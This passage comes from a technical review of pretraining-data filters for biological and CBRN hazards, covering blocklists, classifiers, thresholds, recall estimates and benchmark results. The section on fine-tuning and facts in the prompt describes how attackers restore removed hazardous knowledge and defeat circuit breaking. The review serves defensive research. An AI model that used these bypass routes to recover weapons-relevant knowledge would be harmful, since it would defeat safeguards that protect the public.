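| Web documents labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | 34% |

The rewritten papers were supposed to stop the classifier from treating scientific prose as a sign of hazard. But the researchers rewrote every hazardous paper and only a sample of the harmless ones, so 71% of the rewrites are hazardous, compared with 21% of the originals. A classifier could therefore learn to associate biology in the style of a lecture with hazard. The web documents reduce this risk, since most of them are harmless.

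The blocklist had escalated all of these web documents, so the classifier was trained on about 60,000 documents of the kind it would later receive.

A whole document is flagged if any one of its chunks scores high, but this rule mainly affects books and full-length papers. The average pretraining document has about 1,200 tokens, well within ModernBERT's limit, so most documents are a single chunk.

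O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the annealing documents. This threshold flags a document even if the classifier assigns it a 98% probability of being harmless. They also prepared a version with the conventional threshold of 0.5.

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Share of escalated annealing documents removed |
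|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% | 100% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | not given | 4.96% | 53% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% | 22% |

At the lower threshold, the classifier returned only about half of the escalated documents to the annealing data. Many of the documents it removed were plainly harmless. The paper prints twelve randomly chosen examples, two from each of six sources. They include a report on oil prices, an article on a cancelled basketball tournament, a question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and a set of French translation exercises. The first two mention Covid-19, which the researchers name as a common cause of false positives. The software question must have matched two listed terms by accident, or it would not have reached the classifier.

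Llama labelled about 8,500 of the 75,000 escalated web documents in the training, validation and test sets as hazardous, which gives a rough estimate of 11.4% for the blocklist's precision on the web. If the researchers drew these documents at random, about 0.96% of the pretraining corpus, or 3.9 million documents, was both escalated and hazardous by Llama's standard. That standard was broad, because the researchers prompted Llama to label borderline cases as hazardous and to lean towards that label for technical text about Covid-19.

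At the 0.5 threshold, the classifier removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, almost exactly the share that Llama labeled hazardous. This suggests that the classifier learned how often Llama labels documents hazardous, but it doesn't prove that the two would pick the same documents.

### A recall test on documents the blocklist had chosen

O'Brien and colleagues report that the blocklist has a recall of 98.02% on a test set of expert-labelled documents and their rewrites. Recall rose slightly, to 98.21%, when they added web documents labelled by Llama, which suggests that the list works as well on web pages as on papers.

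It isn't, because every one of the added web documents came from the set that the blocklist had already escalated. The list could not miss any of them. The published figures confirm this. The first test set had 9,782 hazardous documents, of which 98.02% is 9,588. If the list also caught all 1,027 hazardous web documents, its recall on the enlarged set would be

$$\frac{9{,}588 + 1{,}027}{9{,}782 + 1{,}027} = \frac{10{,}615}{10{,}809} = 98.21\%$$

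which is the reported figure to the last digit. Precision gives a second check. It fell from 58.28% to 44.02%, and that is exactly what happens if the list flagged all 6,637 harmless web documents too.

| Test documents | Hazardous | Flagged | Harmless | Flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled texts and rewrites | 9,782 | 9,588 | 12,884 | about 6,864 | 98.02% | 58.28% |
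| Web documents already escalated | 1,027 | 1,027 | 6,637 | 6,637 | 100% by construction | 13.4% |
| Both | 10,809 | 10,615 | 19,521 | about 13,501 | 98.21% | 44.02% |

The blocklist's recall on ordinary web text was therefore never measured. The 98.02% comes from a narrow test. Three quarters of the hazardous documents in it are rewrites of papers, so it covers only 2,444 separate papers, and the prompts for the lecture and article rewrites included an instruction to keep the technical terminology. All the papers come from the collection that also supplied the list's terms, although the researchers kept each paper and its rewrites in the same split, so the list was not built from the papers used to test it. A forum post in everyday language, or a page in Russian, could easily contain fewer than two of the terms.

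In the same test, the blocklist wrongly flagged about 53% of the harmless documents in the first set. The harmless documents were mostly on general biology, but some covered other subjects, such as economics or physics, so the false positive rate for biology alone is probably higher. Without a second stage, this blocklist would remove more than half of papers like these, even though it flags only 8.42% of the web corpus.

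An elusion test on the documents that the blocklist passed would have provided the missing estimate of recall. It would also have been much easier here than in the invented corpus, because hazardous documents were about ten times as common by Llama's standard and Llama could do the first reading. Suppose Llama had labelled 75,000 of the 375 million documents that the blocklist passed, as many as it labelled among those the blocklist flagged. If it found no hazardous documents, the blocklist would have missed at most about 15,000 at 95% confidence, and its recall would be at least 99.6%. If it found 75, the estimate would be 375,000 missed documents and a recall of about 91%. An expert could read those 75 in a day or two to see which were false alarms.

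This would have taken little compute, since the paper's compute budget lists a job that appears to cover Llama's labelling, at 0.14% of the compute used to train one model. The estimate would still leave out any hazardous document that Llama failed to recognise. Llama also supplied the blocklist's terms, so Llama and the blocklist might well miss the same documents.

O'Brien and colleagues report no recall, precision or F1 for the classifier at either threshold, only that ModernBERT did better than two older encoders. The product rule for cascades therefore can't be used to calculate the whole pipeline's recall, because the classifier's recall is unknown and the blocklist's is known only for papers and their rewrites.

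The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure the filters' performance on the actual training corpora, because labelling enough documents would have been too hard. They infer from the trained models' low WMDP scores that recall was high enough. This is a reasonable argument for a study of what filtering does to a model, but it is of little use to a developer who needs to know how many hazardous documents remain.

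### What the models learned

O'Brien and colleagues trained models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then annealed them on 50 billion tokens. They tried the blocklist alone (one stage) and the blocklist followed by the classifier at a threshold of 0.0105 (two stages) in every combination across the two phases. Their research group, EleutherAI, published the scores on the model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, which also includes a model filtered at a threshold of 0.5.

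All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the researchers had to replace the text they removed. In pretraining, the filtered models went through the remaining corpus slightly more than once. When the researchers filtered the annealing data with both stages, they replaced the removed text with documents that the blocklist had escalated and the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text similar. A comparison between two filters therefore also reflects differences in the replacement text.

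Deep Ignorance measured hazardous knowledge with two tests. The first used 868 multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP, left after the researchers removed 405 that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second was a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together. The researchers calculated the probability the model gave each answer, adjusted it for length, and counted the highest as the model's choice. Guessing would score 25% on both tests. The general average covers four tests: MMLU (questions on 57 academic subjects), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation).

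| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | Hazardous average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| One stage | One stage | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| One stage | Two stages | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 57.88% |
| Two stages | Two stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 57.37% |
| Two stages | One stage | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% | 56.22% |
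| Two stages, threshold 0.5 | Two stages, threshold 0.5 | 38.02% | 29.37% | 33.70% | 55.83% |

The four main filter combinations cut the hazardous average by 8.7 to 9.8 points, or about 60% to 67% of the distance between the unfiltered model's score and guessing. Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format does not explain the drop. When the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on a further 98,764 multiple-choice documents, both scores rose by about two points and the gap between them remained.

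The four combinations differ from one another by only 1.07 points. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which gives about 1.6 points for the multiple-choice test and 1.3 for the cloze test. The difference between two models' averages then has a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 2 points, since the two tests share many questions. It would be somewhat smaller if the models tend to fail on the same questions. There was also only one training run per combination, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between identical runs. On this evidence the four combinations can't be ranked.

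The scores before annealing also suggest that the second stage's mistakes mattered little. EleutherAI lists a hazardous average of 29.47% for the model pretrained with the one-stage filter and 29.12% for the model pretrained with the two-stage filter. If those mistakes had mattered much, the one-stage model should have scored lower, because its filter removed more text.

At a threshold of 0.0105, the classifier's misses had very little effect. It returned 3.9 million annealing documents that the blocklist had escalated, and models trained with them scored about the same on the hazardous questions as models trained without them. Raising the threshold to 0.5 had a larger effect, increasing the hazardous average from 30.50% to 33.70%. This reversed about a third of the reduction, and scores rose on both tests. The difference is probably real, though not far outside the range of chance. It suggests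 that documents scoring between 0.0105 and 0.5 contain a fair amount of the knowledge the questions test, and that the conventional threshold of 0.5 would have been a poor choice.

The same result may not hold in a larger model. The cloze scores are already about 25%, so that test can't distinguish a filter that misses 1% of hazardous documents from one that misses 5% if both leave the model guessing. The models are also weak for their size. The unfiltered one answered 43% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had far more training, answered 65% correctly. A model that learns more from each document might learn more from the ones a filter misses.

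The multiple-choice scores of 34% to 37% also show that the filtered models kept some ability to answer the questions. Circuit breaking, a method applied after training, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Adding it to the model trained with one-stage filtering throughout lowered the multiple-choice score from 35.37% to 25.00%, though the general average also fell by about three points. The ten points that circuit breaking removed could have come from missed documents, from related biology that the filter was not meant to remove, or from skill at eliminating wrong answers, and benchmark scores alone can't separate these sources.

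### Did filtering cost anything?

O'Brien and colleagues report no loss of ability outside biology, and some filtered models have a higher general average than the unfiltered one. These apparent gains deserve little weight because they come mostly from LAMBADA, on which the unfiltered model scored 47.08% in the main results and 51.87% in another of the paper's tables. The second table's scores would raise the unfiltered model's general average from 56.05% to 57.3% and cut the best filtered model's lead from 1.8 points to about half a point. LAMBADA scores also vary between training stages, as the unfiltered model scored 63.03% before annealing.

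MMLU is more informative because it tests knowledge. The unfiltered model scored 44.92%. The two models with one-stage annealing scored 43.21% and 43.16%, and the two with two-stage annealing scored 44.82% and 43.91%. Using the blocklist alone on scientific text could plausibly cause a small loss, since it flags so many harmless biology papers. The second stage seems to have recovered some of that loss, although the extra biology text that replaced the removed documents may have helped.

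An average over 57 subjects can hide a large loss in a few of them. If a filter lowered the model's score by ten points in each of MMLU's four main biology subjects and had no effect on the others, an average that weighted all subjects equally would fall by only 0.7 points.

In a blog post on the project, O'Brien and colleagues say they were surprised at how little harm the blocklist did, and came to see underfiltering as a more common concern than overfiltering. Their results support this for a general-purpose model. A developer who wants a model to help virologists or doctors should be more careful, because such a model depends on the text that this filter removes most often.

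### What the blocklist saves

The whole pipeline took 0.83% of the compute needed to train one model. This is the cost with both stages in both phases.

| Job | Operations | Share of one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from Llama (apparently the labelling of web documents) | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% |
| Generating synthetic text | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
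| Running the classifier on escalated pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 0.22% |
| Running the classifier on escalated annealing documents | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Total, as reported | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% |

More than two thirds of the compute went into preparing the labelled examples and training the classifier. Running it on the escalated documents took only about a quarter of one percent of a training run. Without the blocklist, the classifier would have to process every pretraining document instead of 8.42% of them. If escalated documents were of average length, this would take

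$$\frac{6.92 \times 10^{19}}{0.0842} \approx 8.2 \times 10^{20}$$

operations, or 2.6% of a training run.

Escalated documents are probably longer than average, which would make 2.6% too high. The first section estimated 1.3% for a classifier of this size. The difference would be explained if escalated documents average about 2,500 tokens, twice the length of a typical document in the corpus. The blocklist would then have escalated 8.42% of the documents but about 17% of the text. C4's word list had a similar bias towards long pages. This inference depends on how the researchers counted operations, and they may have included padding, the blank tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length.

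The blocklist therefore saved compute equal to between 1.1% and 2.4% of a training run, but any hazardous documents it missed stayed in the training data. That tradeoff may have been worthwhile for a research project with a compute contract of $476,000 for all its pretraining runs. It is less worthwhile for larger models. The classifier and the language model process the same corpus, so the classifier's share of the compute depends only on their relative sizes. For a model ten times as large, running ModernBERT on everything would take between 0.13% and 0.26% of the training compute. A developer worried about missed documents would then have little reason to keep the blocklist in front of a small classifier, though it would still be useful in front of a large one.

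Counting operations may understate how much time the blocklist saves. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 needed to train one model. The blocklist runs on ordinary processors, so the H100s may have sat idle for much of that time, or the classifier may have used them inefficiently. If the classifier was the bottleneck, running it on the full corpus could have taken as many processor-hours as training the model. But a developer has to filter a corpus only once, however many models they train on it.

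### Fine-tuning and facts in the prompt

To test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still performed worse than the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking alone failed early in the attack, and it failed even under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not affect the filtered models. Filtering out toxic text gave much less protection when the researchers attacked models from *Safety Pretraining*.

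The attack takes little compute, since the four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two processors. The researchers think getting good data would be the main obstacle, and point out that the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce. They call their models resistant to tampering rather than robust, because enough good data would eventually teach any model the subject.

Later work on models of biological sequences is less encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that fine-tuning on the removed viral proteins restored performance almost entirely, although larger models needed more compute. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, could be used to predict virulence without fine-tuning. A simple classifier attached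 to its internal representations did about as well as a model trained without filtering. Patterns in biological sequences may be easier to infer from related examples than facts in scientific prose are.

The removed documents can also be used to strengthen the filter's effect. *DETER* alternates ordinary pretraining on the filtered corpus with steps that make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. To match an unfiltered model's predictions, an attacker starting from a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as after filtering alone. The filter's errors would matter more under this method, because training would suppress a harmless document flagged by mistake instead of leaving it out. Hazardous documents that the filter missed would still be used for ordinary training.

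Improving a filter's recall does not help when the hazardous facts are in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but came close to the unfiltered model when given them. Circuit breaking blocked most of this improvement, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private, because it could give only trusted researchers a version connected to a database of the removed papers.

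## Six filters compared: Anthropic's experiment on weapons text

O'Brien and colleagues settled on one pipeline and varied its thresholds. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic first built several classifiers for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and compared them on a labelled test set. They then pretrained models to compare three filters made from these classifiers, and found that adding the classifier with the best test score made the filter worse.

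### The classifiers

Chen and colleagues count six methods, but their list has five headings, which cover seven classifiers because two of the methods come in two versions. They give scores in the text only for the top two.

| Classifier | What it looks for | What it runs on | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Violations of written rules on CBRN content | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned | Resemblance to labelled harmful text | A model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.94 |
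| Prompted, second version | Violations of rules on another aspect of CBRN | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lower |
| Loss comparison, fine-tuned | Text that a specialised model predicts unusually well | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lower |
| Loss comparison, prompted | The same, with harmful examples in the prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lower |
| fastText | Words and adjacent pairs | Ordinary processors | Lower |
| Named entities | Density of listed names | Text lookup | Not scored |

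The string search costs least, and the four classifiers that use Sonnet cost much more than the rest.

For the fine-tuned classifier, Chen and colleagues refer to a method Anthropic developed to screen chats. The method starts from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless categories. Anthropic says developers use the constitution to generate many synthetic prompts and answers, vary their style and language, and train a classifier on the result. The prompted classifier applies a constitution directly, without this training.

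The loss comparison, which Chen and colleagues took from Mindermann and colleagues (2022), is the one method here that no earlier section has covered. It needs an ordinary language model and a "canary", a copy that specialises in harmful CBRN text. Both models read the document, and the filter compares how well they predict it:

$$s(d) = L_{\text{ordinary}}(d) - L_{\text{canary}}(d)$$

Here *L* is the average loss per token. The difference in loss is large only where the canary's specialisation helped. It is close to zero when both models predict a text well, such as a cake recipe, or poorly, such as a page of tax law. If the ordinary model has a loss of 2.6 and the canary 2.1, the canary gives each token, on average, e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times the probability that the ordinary model does.

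Chen and colleagues made one canary by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents, and the other by putting harmful documents into the prompt of a "helpful-only" model, which wasn't trained to refuse. Unlike Ngo and colleagues' slogans, this method doesn't depend on a document expressing an opinion, so it could work on a laboratory protocol. But every document has to go through two large models, and a canary can get better at predicting the style of its examples as well as their content, in which case harmless text in the same style would score high too.

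Chen and colleagues did not score the entity list because they designed it to catch only specific harms. F1 would have been a misleading measure. A list that caught a tenth of the harmful documents with no false positives would have an F1 of 0.18, but it could still be worth running alongside another filter.

### A test set made of exam answers

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless half by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a helpful-only version of the same model produced the harmful half by answering CBRN questions from WMDP.

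This test is harder in one respect than comparing weapons text with random web pages. Both halves are answers to science exam questions, and nearly the same model wrote them, so a classifier that had only learned to recognise scientific prose would do badly.

In other respects, the test is unlike filtering real pretraining data. The web contains news reports, patents, forum threads and textbooks with one dangerous chapter, and few of them look like an answer to an exam question. The labels come from the questions, so an answer could count as harmful without anyone reading it. Because WMDP leaves out the most sensitive questions, some of the "harmful" answers are probably ordinary textbook material. WMDP also has no questions written for the radiological and nuclear parts of CBRN.

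The gap between the top two classifiers is small as well. If the set held 1,000 documents of each kind, and each classifier made as many false positives as false negatives, an F1 of 0.96 would mean 40 false positives and 40 false negatives, and 0.94 would mean 60 of each. The prompted classifier may also have had a slight advantage, since Sonnet was classifying text that Sonnet had written.

Neither score is a good guide to precision on a corpus. A classifier that wrongly flagged 4% of harmless documents would have a precision of about 2% in the invented corpus. The true figure should be higher, because most web pages are much easier to tell from weapons text than a chemistry answer is, but this test set doesn't measure how much higher.

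Anthropic had a similar problem with a classifier for nuclear topics in chats. The company reports that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic data capture poorly. The classifier flagged some harmless discussions of current events, and they were recognized as harmless only after a further step reviewed several flagged conversations together.

Chen and colleagues did read samples of the real documents that their classifiers had flagged, and found that these matched the information they wanted to remove. Like the reading by Blair and Maron's lawyers, this checks precision but not recall.

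### Three filters, tested by pretraining

Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so every filter that Chen and colleagues took into pretraining ran the small fine-tuned classifier on every document. They tested this classifier alone, with the entity list flagging documents in parallel, and with the prompted Sonnet classifier in what they call a "2-step classifier". The name and Sonnet's cost suggest a cascade, in which Sonnet checked only the documents that the small model had flagged and could clear them.

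They trained models from scratch in pairs, one on unfiltered and one on filtered text. To keep the number of training examples equal, they drew the filtered set from a larger pool. They then expressed each result relative to the unfiltered model. For multiple-choice tests with accuracy *a* and a chance level of 25%, the score is

$$s = \frac{a_{\text{filtered}} - 25\%}{a_{\text{unfiltered}} - 25\%}$$

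and for prose and code, where they measured perplexity (PPL), it is

$$s = 2 - \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{filtered}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

A score of 1 means filtering changed nothing. On a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, 0 means the filtered model is guessing. Code is scored by perplexity, so 0.95 on code (a 5% rise in perplexity) is not the same size of loss as 0.95 on MMLU.

A good filter should lead to a low score on WMDP and scores near 1 on everything else. Chen and colleagues compared the three filters at a range of thresholds on WMDP and on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. They chose those MMLU subjects because they had seen an overly aggressive filter lower scores most there.

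Adding the entity list brought no consistent improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier already caught much of the harmful text containing the listed names. This is plausible, because running two filters in parallel helps only when one catches documents that the other misses. The experiment may also have been too imprecise to detect a small gain. The two published accuracies have a margin of error of ±0.4 points. If the other runs were similar, each relative score is uncertain by about 0.06, which would hide an extra one or two per cent of recall.

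The two-step filter did worse than either of the others. Models trained on its output scored slightly higher on the hazardous WMDP questions than models trained on unfiltered text.

### Why the better classifier made a worse filter

Chen and colleagues find the result somewhat surprising. They think that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones on which the prompted classifier had ranked first, and that written rules may not capture what counts as harmful.

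Adding a second stage would probably have reduced recall somewhat even without such a difference, because a second stage can only return documents to the corpus. A good second stage improves precision, which should have helped the chemistry and biology scores and left the WMDP score about the same as with the small model alone, or a little higher.

But this explanation alone can't account for such a large loss. Sonnet's F1 of 0.96 implies a recall of at least 92%, because recall can't be lower than F1/(2 − F1), its value when precision is perfect. Sonnet therefore missed at most 8% of the harmful documents in the test set. If both classifiers had done as well on the corpus as they did in testing, the two-step filter would still have made more than nine tenths of the small model's correct removals. For the whole benefit to disappear, Sonnet must have cleared most of the documents that taught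 the answers to WMDP questions. Chen and colleagues are therefore probably right that its test score did not carry over to real documents. In the cascade, every harmful document that Sonnet wrongly cleared went back into the corpus. If the same two classifiers had run in parallel, Sonnet's misses would not have reversed any of the small model's removals.

Knowledge may not fall in proportion to the documents removed. If a model can learn a fact from a handful of texts, leaving 20% of them instead of 10% might matter a lot. Some evidence suggests that missed documents do this kind of damage. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares filtering with a method that confines what a model learns from flagged text to designated parameters, which developers can later remove. When some labels were wrong, that method removed the unwanted knowledge better than filtering did, partly because unflagged documents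 on the same subject mostly changed the same parameters. Even so, a corpus that has lost 80% of its hazardous documents should teach less than one that has lost none, and the two-step filter showed no reduction.

Another possibility is that Sonnet applied its rules correctly. Much of the knowledge that WMDP tests appears in ordinary virology reviews and chemistry textbooks, which a rule against weapons content gives no reason to remove. In the test set, the same knowledge came as a direct answer to a pointed question, which looks much more like the exchanges that constitutions for chat screening are meant to catch. If so, the two-step filter may have removed the worst documents and kept the background reading, and WMDP would be a poor way to judge it.

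An expert could settle much of this by labeling 400 documents that the small model flagged and Sonnet cleared. That would be enough to estimate the hazardous share to within five percentage points, and at a minute per document it would take less than seven hours.

None of these explanations accounts for the slight rise in hazardous knowledge. If Sonnet had cleared everything, the filtered corpus would have been another sample from the same pool, with a score of about 1. Removing only harmless documents increases the hazardous share of the remainder, but if the removed documents are 1% of the corpus, that share rises by only about a hundredth of its former value. Chance seems the most likely cause, given the margin of error. Text quality could also have played a part. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that classifiers that select good-quality text help partly by removing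 bad text. If the pages Sonnet confirmed for removal were mostly crude or rambling, the text that replaced them could have taught the model more science of every kind.

A second stage can avoid this failure. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier did little harm as a second stage because its threshold was very low. A prompted classifier that answers yes or no has no threshold to lower, so its developers would have to rewrite its rules or ask it for a score. Anthropic later adopted a cascade for screening chats, in which a stronger classifier reviews only the exchanges that a lighter one flags. According to Anthropic, this lets the first classifier flag more harmless exchanges without annoying users.

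Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. They would probably not have chosen it from F1 scores, because the prompted classifier scored highest and combining the two looked sensible. They needed pretraining runs to see that the fine-tuned classifier alone was the better choice, and few developers can afford a run for every filter they consider. Smaller models would make the comparison cheaper, but a model that learns almost nothing about a hazard even without filtering can't show whether a filter works.

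### A third of a small score

Chen and colleagues report their main result at a threshold of 0.939, where accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction relative to the chance level:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

Subtracting chance is the right way to compare the two models, but the percentage sounds larger than the change it describes.

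| Way of stating the result | Unfiltered | Filtered | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 points |
| Accuracy above chance | 8.7 points | 5.8 points | 33% |
| Answers known, if the model guesses the rest | 11.6% | 7.7% | 3.9 points |

The last row is based on the assumption that a model has either learned an answer or picks one of four at random. On that assumption, the unfiltered model had learned the answers to 116 questions in every thousand, and filtering reduced that number by 39.

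The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the ±0.4 on each accuracy is a standard error, the difference is about five times its own standard error. But the ±0.4 may instead describe the variation between repeated runs or prompts, because WMDP has fewer than 4,000 questions, and sampling error alone would be about 0.8 points even if the models had answered all of them. Chen and colleagues also chose the threshold after seeing results for several on the same questions, which probably exaggerates the drop slightly.

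Both accuracies are also below the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. A model that had learned to slightly favor longer answers would score a few points above chance without any knowledge of weapons. No filter could remove those points, so the filter would have removed more than a third of the model's real knowledge.

O'Brien wrote that both teams had reached the same broad conclusion by different methods. Their results on multiple-choice questions are close when measured as a share of the unfiltered model's above-chance score. His team's two-stage filter cut that score by 43% at the low threshold and 28% at 0.5, compared with 33% for Chen and colleagues' filter. His models lost more points, 7.7 and 5.0, because his unfiltered model started with a higher score. However, the question sets differ, and Chen and colleagues don't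 report how much of the corpus their filter removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards often omit this figure too, which makes it hard to compare filters precisely.

At the chosen threshold, scores did not drop significantly on any of the tests of harmless material. Across all thresholds, filtering did not seem to hurt results on prose, code, MMLU as a whole or its chemistry and biology questions, while the mathematics results were noisy and moved in both directions. This is encouraging, but a weak model's scores also have little room to fall on these tests. If the model answered the biology questions only a few points better than chance, it could lose a fair part of its biology knowledge without a significant change in its score.

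Chen and colleagues give the size of their models only as "medium". A larger model would learn more about weapons, and much of that might remain after a reduction of a third. If an unfiltered model scored 73%, removing a third of its above-chance score would bring it down to 57%, far above the medium model's score before filtering. The reduction might also differ from a third in larger models. They may be better at making up for missing text, although Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text became more effective as models grew.

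## Filtering medical text: embedding classifiers and the cost of their errors

Chen and colleagues' models learned so little about weapons that small differences between filters were hard to see. Rathi and Radford avoided this problem by filtering out medicine instead. Small models learn a measurable amount of medicine, so the researchers could train many of them on differently filtered text. They could also publish the filtered models' answers without helping anyone build a weapon.

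A developer who removes text on dangerous pathogens wants to keep the rest of biology. Rathi and Radford set up a similar problem by making medicine the forget domain and including the closely related field of biology in the retain domain. They defined medicine by the topics of three tests: Indian medical entrance exams, the US medical licensing exam and the medical subjects of MMLU. The filter and the tests therefore share a definition, as with WMDP. Diagnosis, drugs, human physiology and virology counted as medical, while public health, psychiatry and pregnancy did not.

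Rathi and Radford trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They chose it because even their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, did badly on medical questions after training on ordinary web text.

### Labelling individual tokens

The filters in earlier sections keep or remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford also built a filter that labels every token, so it can cut two sentences about catheters out of an article on hospital architecture. Training it required millions of labelled tokens, far more than people could label by hand.

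Rathi and Radford got the labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another model's internal activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable theme. Their autoencoder takes the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B as input, and one of its features responds to references to health and another to research data on a single drug. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each of the roughly 16,000 features, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical ones. After dropping features whose descriptions fitted poorly, Rathi and Radford had 600.

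A token counts as medical if at least two of the 600 features are very active on it (four standard deviations above their average). The label then spreads to adjacent tokens on which at least one medical feature is active, and keeps spreading until no more tokens qualify. This labels the whole phrase "insert the catheter" as medical, rather than only "catheter". Rathi and Radford chose these settings mostly by inspecting the results, and they describe the labels as noisy.

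Running a model with 9 billion parameters over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample and trained a linear classifier on it. This is the embedding classifier described in the first section, applied to the vector that a frozen network produces for each token in its context. They kept the network frozen partly because fine-tuning it on noisy labels would have made it easier to learn accidental patterns. They trained on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from a mixture of about three quarters academic papers and one quarter web pages.

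### Which embeddings separate medicine best

The classifier needs context from both sides of a word, since "virus" can be a term from virology or computer security. Encoders such as ModernBERT provide this context. Rathi and Radford also trained pairs of ordinary language models, one processing text left to right and the other right to left, and joined their vectors.

| Network that supplies the embeddings | Parameters | F1 on validation data | F1 on web pages |
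|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large | 395 million | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| Small encoder trained on FineWeb-Edu | 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Pair of language models trained on FineWeb-Edu | 2 × 61 million | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with half the text from PubMed | 2 × 61 million | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Larger pair | 2 × 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Largest pair | 2 × 224 million | 0.856 | 0.894 |

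The 61-million-parameter pair beat ModernBERT with less than a third of its parameters. Rathi and Radford attribute this to pretraining on text close to the task, and to a training method that suits frozen embeddings. An encoder learns by filling in masked words, which can leave artefacts in its vectors. The table supports the explanation based on training method better than the one based on pretraining text. The biggest single gain came with the switch from an encoder to a pair of language models, although that switch also nearly doubled the parameter count. Adding medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, made almost no difference. The two networks in the final pair have about 448 million parameters together, slightly more than ModernBERT.

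Scoring a token with that pair takes about 0.9 billion operations. Training the 1.8-billion-parameter model takes about 11 billion operations per token, so the filter adds roughly 8% to the training compute. It would add less than 1% for a model ten times as large.

Rathi and Radford set each of the six classifiers to remove exactly 20% of tokens and trained models on the remaining text. The classifiers with higher F1 scores also made better filters.

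The classifier for whole documents used the same embeddings and was trained on labels from Claude Sonnet 4. It reached an F1 of 0.922 on validation data and 0.941 on web pages. These scores can't be compared with the token scores, because the labels came from a different source and identifying what a page is about is easier than identifying which of its words are medical.

The token scores also look better than they would on the corpus itself. Rathi and Radford report 89% accuracy and an F1 of 0.894 for their best token classifier. If both figures come from the same test, they imply that about half of the test tokens were medical. On a corpus where one token in ten is medical, a classifier that caught 89% of the medical tokens and wrongly flagged 11% of the others would have a precision of about 47%.

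### Removing documents or removing tokens

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens. Loss masking keeps medical tokens in the model's context but excludes them from the training loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal excludes them from the loss too, and also replaces each one with a placeholder so that the model never receives it as input. Removal is more thorough but leaves gaps in the text.

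One study compared token and document filters by training models with 521 million parameters and varying the threshold so that between 3% and 50% of all tokens were filtered out. Whenever the two kinds of filter worsened predictions of medical text equally, the token filter worsened predictions of biology text less.

They then measured how the effect changed with model size. For a filtered model trained with compute *C*_f, they estimated the compute *C*_b at which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well. The slowdown is the ratio of the two:

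$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b} \quad \text{where} \quad L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C_b) = L_{\text{filtered}}(C_f)$$

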